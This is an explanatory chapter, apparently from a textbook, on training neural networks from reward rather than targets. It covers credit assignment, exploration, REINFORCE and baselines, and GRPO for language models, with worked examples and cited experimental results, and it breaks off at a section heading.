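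Nobody knew which six numbers would take the hand from a given start to a given goal, so the network had no correct answers to train on. A coach who shouts "aim higher" at least gives a direction for improvement, but a score doesn't provide even that. Even an exact measurement of the miss, such as three centimetres too far to the left, would not have shown which of the six numbers to raise and which to lower, because that depends on how the arm turns forces into movement. Researchers call this the distal error problem, because the known error is at the hand but the network needs errors at its own outputs.

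Some rewards measure the size of the error, but Barto (1995) points out in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia* that they still lack the directional information a target provides. Suppose a network outputs ten binary digits and the feedback is that exactly three are wrong. That gives the size of the error, but there are 120 possible sets of three wrong digits.

A verdict doesn't show how much each of the six numbers contributed to the error, because they produced the movement together. A low score could mean that one number was badly wrong or that all six were slightly wrong. Working out which parts of a system were responsible for a result is called structural credit assignment. Back-propagation solves this problem for hidden units, but only after the output units have received their errors. A verdict doesn't provide those errors, so the problem remains unsolved for the output units.

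Temporal credit assignment is the corresponding problem for actions spread over time. In chess, the reward is zero until the game ends, when it becomes 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. Suppose a program wins in 40 moves although it blundered on move 12 and its opponent failed to notice. The final reward of 1 applies to the blunder as much as to the best move of the game. Only comparing many games would show that such blunders usually lead to defeat. Williams describes a method that spreads credit or blame evenly over all past steps, and reports that it was especially slow. A common remedy is to train a critic to predict the final result at each step. Immediate results can also mislead, since a chess player may give up a piece to win the game.

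The two problems can occur together. A network with ten output units that acts for 40 steps makes 400 choices, and the only feedback on them is a single number at the end.

The arm network learned despite these gaps. After a few thousand movements it was reasonably accurate, even for pairs of positions it had not trained on. Barto says it needed this much practice because it had to search through combinations of six numbers for every pair of positions. Methods that use a model of the arm usually need fewer movements because they learn more from each one. In some tasks, though, the right actions are easier to learn than a model of their effects.

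### Why the learner has to explore

A reward applies only to the output the network tried, so the network has to try others as well. Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, compare this to looking for a mobile-phone signal in an area with poor coverage. The caller walks around and checks the signal strength. A single reading doesn't show where the signal is best or which way to go next, so the caller has to compare readings from different places to find a direction.

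They also argue that exploration is logically necessary. "Better" describes a relation between two actions, so a learner can't recognise the better one by looking at it alone, the way someone searching a telephone directory can recognise the name "Adam Smith". The learner has to try both actions, including the worse one.

This argument depends on the learner being unable to tell from a reward whether a higher one was possible. If verdicts are reliable and "good" is the highest reward, the learner still has to explore until its first success, but it can then stop without making any comparison.

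When verdicts are unreliable, a learner has to keep searching even after a success. Suppose one action succeeds 50% of the time and another 80%, and a learner tries each once, then always takes the action with the higher success rate so far. In one run out of ten (0.5 × 0.2), the worse action succeeds on its first try and the better one fails. The better action's recorded rate is then zero and the other's always stays above zero, so the learner never tries the better action again. To avoid this, it must sometimes take the action that looks worse, which usually reduces its reward. This conflict between exploration and exploitation does not arise in ordinary supervised learning.

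Exploration does not have to be random. Barto (2019) writes in *Reinforcement Learning* that a learner can choose what to try in very sophisticated ways, as long as it does not completely know the outcome in advance.

### One binary output, and exclusive-or again

How much a good-or-bad verdict leaves out depends on the task. When a network has one binary output, only one value is right, and the verdict is immediate and reliable, the verdict leaves out almost nothing, because a 1 judged bad should have been a 0. Exclusive-or can be set up this way, and a very short program could then turn every verdict into a target and run ordinary back-propagation. Learning exclusive-or from reliable verdicts therefore tests whether a method can train hidden units, but hardly tests whether it can learn without a target.

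Kaelbling's experiments in *Associative Reinforcement Learning* support this distinction even when the verdicts are unreliable. One of her tasks had three binary inputs, and the right output was 1 unless all three inputs were the same. Like exclusive-or, this function is not linearly separable. The probability of receiving a reward of 1 was 0.9 for the right output and 0.1 for the wrong one. The table gives averages over 100 runs of 3,000 steps, except for the rows "random answers", "always answering 1" and "best possible", which were calculated from the reward probabilities.

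| Method | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.500 |
| Always answering 1 | 0.700 |
| Network with hidden units, trained by back-propagation | 0.741 |
| Linear unit | 0.746 |
| Linear unit with extra inputs for pairs of input values | 0.890 |
| Separate success counts for each of the eight inputs | 0.897 |
| Best possible | 0.900 |

The method that counted successes had only the same kind of noisy verdicts and came very close to the best possible result, so the verdicts contained enough information. The network did little better than a machine that always answers 1, and no better than a unit without hidden units. Kaelbling notes that the network's settings were hard to tune and that it was still improving when the runs ended. She also warns that the errors it worked from were not always correct, so the noise may have contributed to its poor result.

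Counting also has a limitation, because it learns about each input separately. Another of her tasks had ten binary inputs, and a run was long enough to show each of the 1,024 combinations only about three times. Counting did worst of all the methods on that task, with an average reward of 0.72, compared with 0.76 for the network.

### Many possible outputs

If a network has K possible outputs and only one is right, a bad verdict rules out one output and leaves K − 1. This is a small problem when the outputs are the ten digits, but a network with ten binary outputs has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible answers to each input. A learner that tries them one by one, without repeats, needs about 512 tries on average to find the right answer, while a teacher needs to give it only once.

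Ackley and Littman point out in *Generalization and scaling in reinforcement learning* that the number of verdicts needed grows exponentially, doubling with each additional binary output. If a task has n binary inputs and n binary outputs, and each of the 2ⁿ possible input patterns has its own right answer, a method that treats every pattern separately needs about 4ⁿ verdicts. With n = 10, that is about a million verdicts, compared with 1,024 examples from a teacher. A learner can do better only if the task has some regularity that lets success on one pattern help with others.

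A single good-or-bad verdict requires extra tries mostly because it combines ten judgements into one. The table compares how many tries it takes to identify ten binary digits for one input under different kinds of reliable feedback.

| Feedback after each try | Tries needed |
|---|---|
| The right ten digits | 1 |
| A separate verdict on each digit | 1 |
| The number of correct digits | at most 10 |
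| One verdict on all ten together | about 512 on average |

A separate verdict on each digit is as informative as a target here, because each digit has only two possible values. If the learner knows only how many digits are correct, it can change one digit at a time and see whether the number rises or falls. It has to work out for itself which digits are wrong, but this takes only a few tries. If it gets a single verdict on all ten digits, a try with nine digits right gets the same "bad" as a try with none right.

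The same example shows why a derivative that exists in theory may be of little practical use. Suppose each output unit picks its digit at random and is right half the time. The chance that all ten are right is 1 in 1,024. If one unit becomes slightly more likely to be right, the expected reward rises by only 1/512 of that improvement, since the other nine digits also have to be right. Almost every attempt earns nothing. If the other nine units were each right 90% of the time, the same improvement would count for about 0.39 of its size, roughly 200 times as much. So the learning signal is weakest at the start, when the network needs it most. (How much information a verdict carries is a separate question, and the answer also depends on how often the network succeeds.)

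### Noisy verdicts and several right answers

When feedback is noisy, a bad verdict doesn't prove that the other output was right, even when there are only two possible outputs. If the right output succeeds with probability 0.9 and the wrong one with probability 0.1, and both seemed equally likely to be right beforehand, then after a bad verdict the other output is 90% likely to be right. Kaelbling mentions a harder case, where two actions succeed with probabilities 0.2 and 0.1. Both usually fail, so one failure makes it only about 53% likely that the other action is better. A learner needs roughly 100 tries of each action before the expected difference between their success rates is twice the typical chance error. A method that only discourages whatever fails will discourage both actions most of the time.

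Rewards compare more favourably with explicit targets when a task has several acceptable answers. Ackley and Littman set a task in which the output must contain as many 1s as the input, in any order. If the input has nine digits and four of them are 1s, 126 of the 512 possible outputs are acceptable, and random guessing finds one in about four tries. A teacher who supplied one of the 126 as the target would correct the network for producing any of the other 125.

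Conflicting targets can be worse than one arbitrary target. Suppose a network has two output units, and both 01 and 10 are acceptable. If each is the target in half the training examples, the squared error is lowest when both units give 0.5. A network that then picks each digit independently with these probabilities will produce an unacceptable output, 00 or 11, half the time. Rewarding any acceptable output does not push the network towards this compromise.

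A good-or-bad verdict also leaves the network free to find a simple solution. In the nine-digit task, a method that treated each input separately ended up with hundreds of output patterns, while a network trained by reward regularly used just ten. The ten ran from all 0s to all 1s, with one digit changing at each step.

### Turning one kind of task into the other

Any supervised task can become a reward task. The designer computes the loss from the target as usual, hides the target from the learner, and gives a higher reward for a lower loss. Barto and Dietterich say it is unclear why anyone would want to do this, because it makes the problem harder.

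They argue that the conversion does not generally work in reverse, from reward learning to supervised learning. A supervised learner tries to reproduce a function from examples of its values, while a reward learner tries to find the action with the highest reward, which the rewards of other actions do not identify. A reward learner can store a good action as a target once it discovers one, but only after doing the search that a teacher would have made unnecessary.

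One apparent way round this is to use regret as the loss. Regret is the reward of the best action minus the reward of the action taken:

regret(x) = R(x\*) − R(x)

Here x is the action taken, R is the reward and x\* is the best action. Regret is zero for the best action and positive for any worse one, as a loss should be. But the learner cannot calculate regret without knowing the reward of the best action, which normally means knowing the best action, and Barto and Dietterich observe that anyone who knows the best action no longer needs the loss.

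Knowing the highest possible reward doesn't tell a learner how to get it. Suppose the phone caller has three bars and learns that five are available somewhere. The regret is two bars, but the caller still doesn't know which way to walk. Mathematically, the highest reward, R(x\*), is a constant, so the slope of the regret is the slope of the reward with its sign reversed. Regret fails as a loss for back-propagation mainly because that slope is still unknown.

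Tasks with several steps add another difficulty. A network can learn to steer a car from recordings of an expert driver, which supply a target at every moment. But the recordings contain only positions a good driver gets into. After a small mistake, the car's right wheels may be off the road, a position for which the network has no examples. Barto and Dietterich note that even a network that is right 99.99% of the time on the expert's positions could crash after one such mistake. They conclude that supervised learning would not be enough even with a perfect teacher.

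A teacher who only demonstrates does not show the learner what to do in positions it reaches by mistake. A teacher who also gave the right action for those positions would fill this gap. The ALVINN driving project of 1991 tried something similar by generating artificial examples with the car far off the road. A learner that practises with rewards reaches such positions through its own mistakes and receives feedback on what it does there.

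### Judging without being able to demonstrate

The main advantage of reward is that people can often judge a result they could not have produced. Barto and Dietterich give the examples of playing master-level chess and controlling a national power grid. Few people, if any, can do these things well, but it is much easier to see whether a game was won or the power stayed on. If training for such tasks required targets, it would be limited to what the available teachers can do.

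Barto (2019) says a key strength of reinforcement learning is that the source of the reward need not know the correct action. He compares this source to a film critic, who can dislike a film without having a better one in mind. The critic does not need to observe the actions either. Someone can judge whether a movement was graceful without knowing anything about the nerve signals that produced it, but a teacher supplying targets would have to specify those signals.

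A learner trained by reward can therefore surpass the people who judge it. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the early 1990s, learned by reinforcement, and Barto and Dietterich report that human experts changed how they played certain positions after studying its play. The experts could not have supplied those moves as targets, because they would have chosen different ones.

Someone still has to decide what earns a reward, and an obvious choice can fail. Williams reports early experiments in which networks received rewards instead of targets on ordinary supervised tasks. Some of the more obvious reward functions had severe false maxima, the counterpart of poor local minima in a loss. The networks often found a solution only when the researchers chose the reward function carefully.

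## Using the network's own output as the target, weighted by reward

The simplest way to use back-propagation with good-or-bad feedback is to use the network's own outputs as targets. The network samples a definite output, using its output values as probabilities, and somebody judges the result. If the feedback is good, the sampled output becomes the target for that input, and back-propagation proceeds as usual.

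In the worked example, the small network's output unit gives 0.561 for the input (1, 0), and the right answer is 1. The network's answer is 1 with probability 0.561 and 0 otherwise. If the answer is 1 and the feedback is good, the target is 1, the difference between target and output is 0.439, and every later step is the same as in the supervised update.

*Learning and Problem Solving with Multilayer Connectionist Systems* (Anderson, 1986) describes an early system of this kind. Most earlier research on learning from reward had used networks with a single layer of adjustable weights. Anderson's system used back-propagation to train the hidden units, reinforcement learning to choose actions, and a learned evaluation of each situation. It learned to balance a pole on a moving cart and to solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle.

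### After a bad verdict

When feedback is good, the network can use its chosen output as a complete target, but bad feedback only rules that output out. Ackley and Littman compare two assumptions about how the output should then change. One is "don't be like this output", which pushes each output unit away from the digit it picked. The other is "be like its opposite", which takes the opposite digit as the target. If s is the unit's probability of giving 1 and o is the digit it picked, the first uses the difference s − o and the second uses (1 − o) − s.

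| Probability of 1 | Digit picked | "Don't be like this output" | "Be like its opposite" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.561 | 1 | −0.439 | −0.561 |
| 0.9 | 1 | −0.1 | −0.9 |
| 0.9 | 0 | +0.9 | +0.1 |

The two rules always make corrections in the same direction, and only the size differs. When the network is confident and wrong, as in the middle row, the first rule hardly corrects it, while the second corrects it strongly. The second rule amounts to ordinary supervised learning when there is a single binary output and the verdicts are reliable.

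With several output units, both rules are guesswork. If nine of ten digits are right, the verdict is still bad, and either rule pushes all ten units away from what they picked, which is the wrong direction for nine of them.

Ackley and Littman used the opposite digits in an algorithm they call complementary reinforcement back-propagation. One trial goes as follows:

1. Present a random input and compute a probability for each output unit.
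2. Pick a digit for each unit. The algorithm stretches the probabilities first, so that a unit above 0.75 always picks 1 and a unit below 0.25 always picks 0.
3. Obtain a verdict. If it is good, the chosen digits are the targets. If it is bad, the opposite digits are.
4. Back-propagate the errors, with a learning rate ten times smaller after a bad verdict.
5. Run the network again on the same input. If a punished output comes up again, or a rewarded one fails to, repeat the correction.

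They found that the smaller learning rate in step 4 was important. This makes sense because a rewarded output is known to be right, but the opposite of a punished output may also be wrong.

They compared the network with a lookup table, which stores one output for each input and tries the next possible output whenever the feedback is bad. In the majority task, every output digit should be 1 if more than half of the n input digits are 1, and 0 otherwise. The number of tries grew roughly as 1.6ⁿ for the network and 4.2ⁿ for the table. The table was faster on small problems, but the network was faster beyond about 6 digits. Going from 6 digits to 12 would multiply the tries by about 17 for the network and about 5,500 for the table.

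The network could do this because only two of the possible outputs, all 0s and all 1s, are correct, so success on one input helps with many others. Hidden units sped up learning here even though the task is linearly separable. When the task was to copy the input, so that each output digit depended only on the matching input digit, the network did better without hidden units.

A third task required an output of all 0s when the number of 1s in the input was in a middle range, and all 1s otherwise. With two digits this is the complement of exclusive-or. The network learned faster than the table only above about 8 digits, so the table is faster on a problem as small as exclusive-or. Growth of 1.6ⁿ is also still exponential, and Ackley and Littman chose the network's learning rate by hand for every problem size, which somewhat favors the network in the comparison.

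The same algorithm solved a problem that had no single correct answer to use as a target. Given a number from 0 to 31, the network had to produce three numbers from 0 to 7 and two arithmetic operators that combined to give that number, and its output was 13 binary digits in all. In one solution, the network learned to always use the form a + b × 4, as in 1 + 2 × 4 = 9, which is in effect positional notation.

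*A Threshold-based Scheme for Reinforcement Learning in Neural Networks* (Ward, 2016) treats punishment more cautiously. After a good verdict, outputs above 0.5 get the target 1 and the others get 0. After a bad verdict, each output unit gets a random target between 0.45 and 0.55, which weakens the old answer without training the network toward the opposite one. A network with three hidden units learned exclusive-or in 7,550 presentations, compared with 2,182 for supervised training from the same starting weights. Some of that gap probably comes from the scheme itself, because a bad verdict on a single binary output implies that the other answer was right, and a target near 0.5 discards that information.

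Ward's scheme failed on a task that needed two steps. The network had to move an object to the centre of a three-by-three grid, one cell at a time and never diagonally. It learned to do this from the four cells next to the centre but not from the corners, because the first of the two moves from a corner earned no reward. It learned to do it from the corners only after Ward added an output unit that learned to predict reward.

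### Why weighting by reward follows the gradient

The rules so far are plausible guesses about how to treat a verdict. The result of Williams on estimating the slope of expected reward leads to a closely related rule, and the derivation is short. For a given input, let P(y) be the probability that the network produces output y, and R(y) the average reward for y. The expected reward is

J = the sum of P(y) × R(y) over all possible outputs

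Changing a weight w changes how often the network produces each output, but not what that output earns. The slope is therefore

∂J/∂w = the sum of R(y) × ∂P(y)/∂w

A learner can't calculate this sum, because it includes outputs the network has never tried. But the slope of a logarithm is the slope of the original quantity divided by the quantity itself, so ∂P(y)/∂w equals P(y) × ∂log P(y)/∂w. Substituting this gives

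∂J/∂w = the sum of P(y) × R(y) × ∂log P(y)/∂w

A sum weighted by P(y) is an average over the outputs the network produces. The gradient of expected reward is therefore the average of the reward times the gradient of log P(y). The learner can sample one output, observe its reward, and multiply that reward by the gradient of log P(y). This gradient depends only on the network, and the reward is just a number that multiplies it, so the learner doesn't have to differentiate the reward.

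The average stays the same if the learner first subtracts a constant b, called the baseline, from the reward. The subtraction changes the slope by b times the sum of ∂P(y)/∂w, and this sum is zero because the probabilities add up to 1. The baseline may depend on the input but not on the output the network picked.

For a single logistic output unit with output p, log P(y) is log p if the sampled output is 1 and log(1 − p) if it is 0. The slope with respect to p is 1/p in the first case and −1/(1 − p) in the second. Both equal (y − p)/(p(1 − p)). Multiplying by the slope of the logistic curve, p(1 − p), leaves y − p, so the output unit's delta is

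δ = (reward − baseline) × (y − p)

With the cross-entropy loss, the supervised delta was target minus output. Here the sampled output y replaces the target, and the factor in front sets how far the network moves towards it, or away from it if the factor is negative. Williams describes "injecting" the quantity (y − p)/(p(1 − p)), multiplied by reward minus baseline, at each output unit and then running the standard backward pass. With several output units, each has its own y and p, but all share the same reward.

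Williams calls this family of rules REINFORCE, an acronym that describes its formula. With a reward of 1 or 0 and no baseline, the network treats rewarded outputs as targets and ignores the rest. With a reward of +1 or −1, it also learns to move away from unrewarded outputs. Treating the opposite of an unrewarded output as the target does not fit the formula, so the proof doesn't cover that rule. A similar rule from Barto's group, which Williams discusses for comparison, generally found solutions even with the simple reward functions that trapped REINFORCE in false maxima, though both rules were very slow.

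### What a baseline changes

The running example shows the effect of a baseline. The network answers 1 with probability 0.561, and it receives a reward of 1 for answering 1 and no reward for answering 0.

| Sampled output | Probability | Reward | Delta without baseline | Delta with a baseline of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.561 | 1 | 0.439 | 0.2195 |
| 0 | 0.439 | 0 | 0 | 0.2805 |

Without a baseline, the expected delta is 0.561 × 0.439 = 0.246. With the baseline, it is 0.561 × 0.2195 + 0.439 × 0.2805, which is also 0.246. Both match the exact value, p(1 − p), because the expected reward here is p. Since the backward pass preserves averages, hidden unit A's expected delta is 0.058 either way.

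The baseline reduces the noise in the slope estimates. Their variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is about 0.047 without the baseline and about 0.001 with it, so a learner without a baseline would need roughly 50 times as many attempts to estimate the slope equally well. That learner also learns nothing from its failures, whereas with a baseline of 0.5 a failure moves the output up by about as much as a success does.

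A baseline matters even more when every output earns a positive reward. Suppose one answer earns 1 and the other 0.8. Without a baseline, whichever answer the network picks becomes more likely, and an unlucky run of picks can leave it permanently choosing the worse one. With a baseline between 0.8 and 1, every update makes the better answer more likely.

The baseline is usually a running average of past rewards, but this does not minimise the variance. In this example, using the average reward of 0.561 as the baseline gives a variance of about 0.004, while a baseline of 0.439 makes both deltas equal to 0.246 and removes the variance. Williams notes that the best baseline is harder to estimate in general, and that Peter Dayan found only a slight gain in speed from using it in his 1990 simulations.

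No baseline can make up for the network rarely being right. If the network gave the right answer with probability 0.01 instead of 0.561, a teacher's target would produce a delta of 0.99, while the average delta from reward would be 0.0099, a hundred times smaller.

### From one digit to a whole text

A language model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the same formula applies to it. In the earlier example, the model gave "mat" 0.2, "sofa" 0.5 and "moon" 0.3. Suppose it picks "sofa", and the advantage (reward minus baseline) for the finished text is +0.5. The deltas are then 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = +0.25 for "sofa", −0.1 for "mat" and −0.15 for "moon". If the advantage is −0.5, all three signs reverse. The target here is the token the model picked, whereas in ordinary next-token training it comes from text someone else wrote.

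Every token in the attempt gets the same advantage. Li, Nijkamp and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* that a small arithmetic slip in a long derivation gets the same zero reward as complete nonsense. This is the temporal credit assignment problem from the chess example.

A language model also needs a separate baseline for each question, since success on a hard question should count for more than success on an easy one. A critic's prediction of the reward can serve as the baseline, but *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a method that uses less computation, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model attempts each question several times, and the average reward across those attempts is the baseline. Training a seven-billion-parameter model this way raised its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to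 51.7%.

GRPO is now common in what researchers call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the final answer and gives 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a question and two are right. The average reward is 0.25, so the right attempts are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, here 0.433, to get advantages of about +1.73 and −0.58. Each token's delta uses the advantage of its attempt, and the backward pass does the rest. (GRPO also limits how far one update can change a token's probability.)

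The group average breaks the rule that a baseline must not depend on the sampled output, because it includes the attempt's own reward. Without the division by the standard deviation, this only shrinks the expected update, to 7/8 of its size for a group of eight, and leaves its direction unchanged. The division matters more, because it gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never gets right.

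### When every attempt fails

If all the attempts at a question fail, the group average is 0 and every advantage is 0 − 0 = 0, so the question contributes nothing to the gradient. The same happens if all the attempts succeed, though that matters less. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that a group of G attempts contributes nothing is pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ.

| Success rate | Groups of 4 without a gradient | Groups of 16 without a gradient |
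|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.6% | 98.4% |
| 1% | 96.1% | 85.1% |
| 10% | 65.6% | 18.5% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.003% |
| 90% | 65.6% | 18.5% |

At a success rate of 1%, even a group of 16 attempts gives no gradient 85% of the time, because every attempt is wrong. GRPO therefore learns mostly from questions of medium difficulty. *DRIFT* (2026) puts the useful range at success rates between 20% and 80%, where at least 83% of groups contain both right and wrong attempts. The 83% figure matches the result for groups of eight attempts.

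Uninformative groups can be more common than one would expect from the average success rate. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. In an early measurement with two attempts per question, the average success rate was 32.5%. If every question had been equally hard, 56% of groups would have given no gradient. In fact 90% gave none, because the model always failed on more than half of the questions and always succeeded on more than a fifth.

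A group of attempts that all fail may contain a lot of information that the advantages don't reflect. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) describes eight failed attempts at one programming problem. Four used their whole length limit without running any code, and a fifth was cut off after a single failed call. The other three ran code for as long as the rules allowed and settled on a program with a specific design error. These failures need different corrections, but GRPO makes none because all eight rewards are zero, and the usual practice is to discard the group.

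*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared two versions of GRPO at many points in training and found that the version with more all-fail questions tended to perform worse, with a correlation of −0.86. This doesn't establish that all-fail questions cause worse performance, since a weaker model also fails more often. Changing the baseline is a more direct test of the cause.

Nie and colleagues did this by subtracting a fixed baseline of 0.5 from the reward and doubling the result, so a right attempt always has an advantage of +1 and a wrong one −1. When every attempt in a group is wrong, training then pushes the model away from all of them. They compared this method with a common variant of GRPO on the GSM8K test questions. The model answered 25.5% of these questions correctly before training.

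| Attempts per question | Group average as baseline | Fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.4% | 73.8% |
| 8 | 81.7% | 85.8% |

With four attempts per group, 69% of the logged groups gave no gradient under the group average, and the model hardly improved. Doubling the group size fixed most of this problem, so the group average can work if the groups are large enough.

The fixed baseline helps because probabilities add up to 1, so making failed attempts less likely makes other attempts more likely. Nie and colleagues prove that, on average, all-fail groups raise the chance of success. But the average update is proportional to the slope of the success probability, which is close to zero when the model almost never succeeds. For a very hard question, most of the probability taken from one wrong answer goes to other wrong answers. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) notes that no amount of sampling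 helps when the success rate is exactly zero.

### Learning from successes or from failures

The question of what to do after punishment has returned with language models, and the evidence is mixed. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained models only on rewarded attempts and got results competitive with GRPO. They attribute GRPO's main advantage to discarding all-fail questions, those on which every attempt fails, but Nie and colleagues had success removing that feature. Differences in the settings may explain the conflict. With only four attempts per question, many all-fail groups come from questions the model can solve fairly often, and pushing it away from failed answers to those questions is likely to lead to better ones.

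Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested the two halves of the rule separately on two small models. Training only on successes made single attempts more accurate in one of the models. But it also made the model's attempts so alike that, with more than eight attempts per question, the model solved fewer questions than before this training. Training only on failures improved results for any number of attempts up to 256, and often matched or beat GRPO.

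A model can learn a lot from being told only what is wrong. In the "sofa" example, a negative advantage for "sofa" raises the probability of "moon" by more than that of "mat", because the model already gave "moon" a higher probability. Punishment therefore moves probability towards the model's next most likely outputs, which in a well-trained language model are often good. A small network with random weights has no knowledge of which outputs are good.

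The result did not hold for every model. In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with three models and found that training on only successes or only failures was worse than training on both. When one of the models was trained only on failures, it did not improve steadily and eventually produced garbled text, as probability kept shifting from likely tokens to irrelevant ones. When the same model was trained only on successes, it learned to guess answers without working them out.

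In another of the models, Tang and colleagues got the best results by giving failures twice the weight of successes, whereas Ackley and Littman had needed a punishment rate a tenth of the reward rate. A likely reason is the quality of the alternatives, although the experiments also differ in most other ways.

### What the training adds to the starting model

A network that learns only from its own outputs can't reinforce a solution it never produces. Researchers have therefore asked whether this kind of training gives a language model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. They often measure this with pass@k, the share of questions that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If training raises pass@1 but not pass@256, it has mostly made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach.

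Most of the recent evidence supports this. In Nie and colleagues' experiment, the fixed baseline raised pass@1 by 11.9 percentage points but pass@100 by only 2.2. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), Cai, Fang and colleagues trained five models with seven or eight billion parameters on verdicts alone and found that pass@256 fell by 0.5 points on average. They also cite studies with more optimistic conclusions, some of which trained for longer and some of which checked the reasoning as well as the answer.

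Checking the reasoning matters because pass@256 can overstate the starting model's ability. Many of these studies use AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right answer about 23% of the time.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the places where training had changed a model's choices. GRPO had raised the pass@1 of a four-billion-parameter model on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They let the model from before GRPO write the solutions, and replaced its token with the trained model's only where the two models' first choices differed, at about 4% of positions. These replacements raised pass@1 to 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of GRPO's gain.

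The trained model nearly always began with "Alright", and forcing the untrained model to begin the same way recovered a surprising 35% of the gain. The later replacements added more than the opening did, but most of that extra benefit disappeared when Zhang and colleagues used the untrained model's first choice instead of the trained model's at the positions where the two differed. So the training had taught the model what to choose at a few important points.

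The mixture also kept more variety than the trained model. In 256 attempts it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. The gain in accuracy therefore doesn't seem to require all of the narrowing that comes with GRPO. These experiments all used models far smaller than the leading ones, so it is unclear how well the results carry over.

If so few choices matter, giving every token the same advantage is wasteful. In *Learning from Own Solutions*, Shan, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to find the important tokens without outside help. They showed the model one of its own correct attempts and measured how much this changed its prediction at each token of another attempt. Tokens where the prediction changed a lot got larger updates, while the reward still determined the direction. Across five benchmarks in mathematics, programming and multi-step tasks, the method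 improved on GRPO by 8.1%.

### Remedies for questions without a success

The remedies that use the least computation avoid wasting it on uninformative groups. *EP-GRPO* (2026) lists several, including DAPO, which replaces such groups with new samples, and GRESO, which tries to predict which questions will produce them and skips those questions. *Train Less, Learn More* varies the number of attempts per question. Skipping hard questions makes each update more useful, but the model learns nothing from them.

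Other methods create a signal for groups in which every attempt fails. RL-ZVP, which is covered in the *EP-GRPO* survey, bases the signal on how uncertain the model's prediction was at each token. Shan and colleagues pick one failed attempt as a reference and slightly favour the attempts that differ from it most. This encourages the model to try something new, but a more unusual failure isn't necessarily closer to a solution. That is presumably why they keep the signal weak.

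A third approach makes the problem easier until the model sometimes succeeds. *Max Out GRPO Signal* starts each attempt partway through a reference solution, since a model that can't solve a problem from the beginning may still be able to finish it from the halfway point. The success rate rises almost steadily with how much of the solution is supplied, so the trainer can choose an amount at which some attempts succeed and others fail. On the paper's hard problems, ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% within 16 attempts, and the partial solutions made many of the rest usable for training.

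Cai and colleagues used even less outside help. They sampled up to 256 attempts per question to find questions the model could barely solve or just failed to solve. They then had a teacher model write solutions to 20 of these questions, trained the smaller model on the solutions with supervised learning, and trained it further with GRPO. After three rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 points higher than for the starting models, whereas GRPO alone had lowered it slightly.

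Partial solutions and teacher-written solutions both bring back targets, since somebody has to specify the right tokens where the model's own search fails. Written criticism of a failed attempt can also help. Li and colleagues found that it worked better than reward alone on scientific reasoning and programming, but that training on reward alone did best in the end on difficult mathematics and with models that had no earlier fine-tuning.

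## Learning to predict the reward and back-propagating through the prediction

When a network uses its own outputs as targets, the reward only sets how strongly each attempt counts, and the network does not learn how the reward depends on the output. A second way to use back-propagation is to learn an approximate formula for the reward from examples and then differentiate it.

This takes two networks. The acting network produces outputs as before. The predictor receives an input together with the acting network's output and estimates the reward. Training the predictor is an ordinary supervised task, because every attempt supplies an input, an output and the reward they earned, which serves as the target. The reward is a single number, which is too little feedback for an acting network with ten output units but enough for a predictor with one.

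In ordinary training the backward pass stops at the first layer of weights, but the same chain rule also gives the derivative with respect to the inputs. Williams (1986), in *Inverting A Connectionist Network Mapping By Back-Propagation of Error*, used this derivative to find inputs that produce a chosen output. He trained a small network to pronounce seven three-letter words, then kept its weights fixed, chose a target sound and adjusted the letters. Given a c and an n with a gap between them, and the vowel sound of "con", the procedure filled in the o. Some of a predictor's inputs are the acting network's outputs, so the backward pass can continue through them into the acting network and find a correction for each of its weights.

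### A predictor that has to learn exclusive-or

Suppose the task is to output the opposite of a single binary input. The reward is 1 if the output differs from the input and 0 otherwise. The acting network needs only one unit, but the network that predicts the reward needs hidden units because the reward is the exclusive-or of the input and the output.

The OR-minus-AND network can serve as the predictor if its weights are larger. Suppose each hidden unit has input weights of 6, with a bias of −3 for the OR unit and −9 for the AND unit, and the output unit has a weight of 8 from the OR unit, a weight of −8 from the AND unit, and a bias of −4. The network then predicts a reward of 0.96 when input and output differ and 0.03 when they are the same.

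Now suppose the input is 1 and the acting network, a single logistic unit, gives 0.8. One update goes as follows:

1. The predictor receives 1 and 0.8 and predicts a reward of 0.054.
2. The backward pass through the predictor finds that the predicted reward changes by −0.296 per unit of the acting network's output.
3. Multiplying by the slope of the acting unit's own curve, 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, gives that unit a delta of −0.047.
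4. The usual rule changes the acting unit's weights. The predictor's weights stay as they are.

The output correctly moves towards 0, even though nobody supplied a target for it. The size of the correction is less reliable. If the acting network answers 1 with a probability equal to its output, the true expected reward for this input is 1 minus the output, so its slope is −1 everywhere. The predictor's slope is about −0.3 at an output of 0.8 and about −3 at an output of 0.5. A predictor can therefore be accurate for the definite answers 0 and 1 but have slopes between them that are too shallow or too steep by a factor of about three.

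### Munro's experiments

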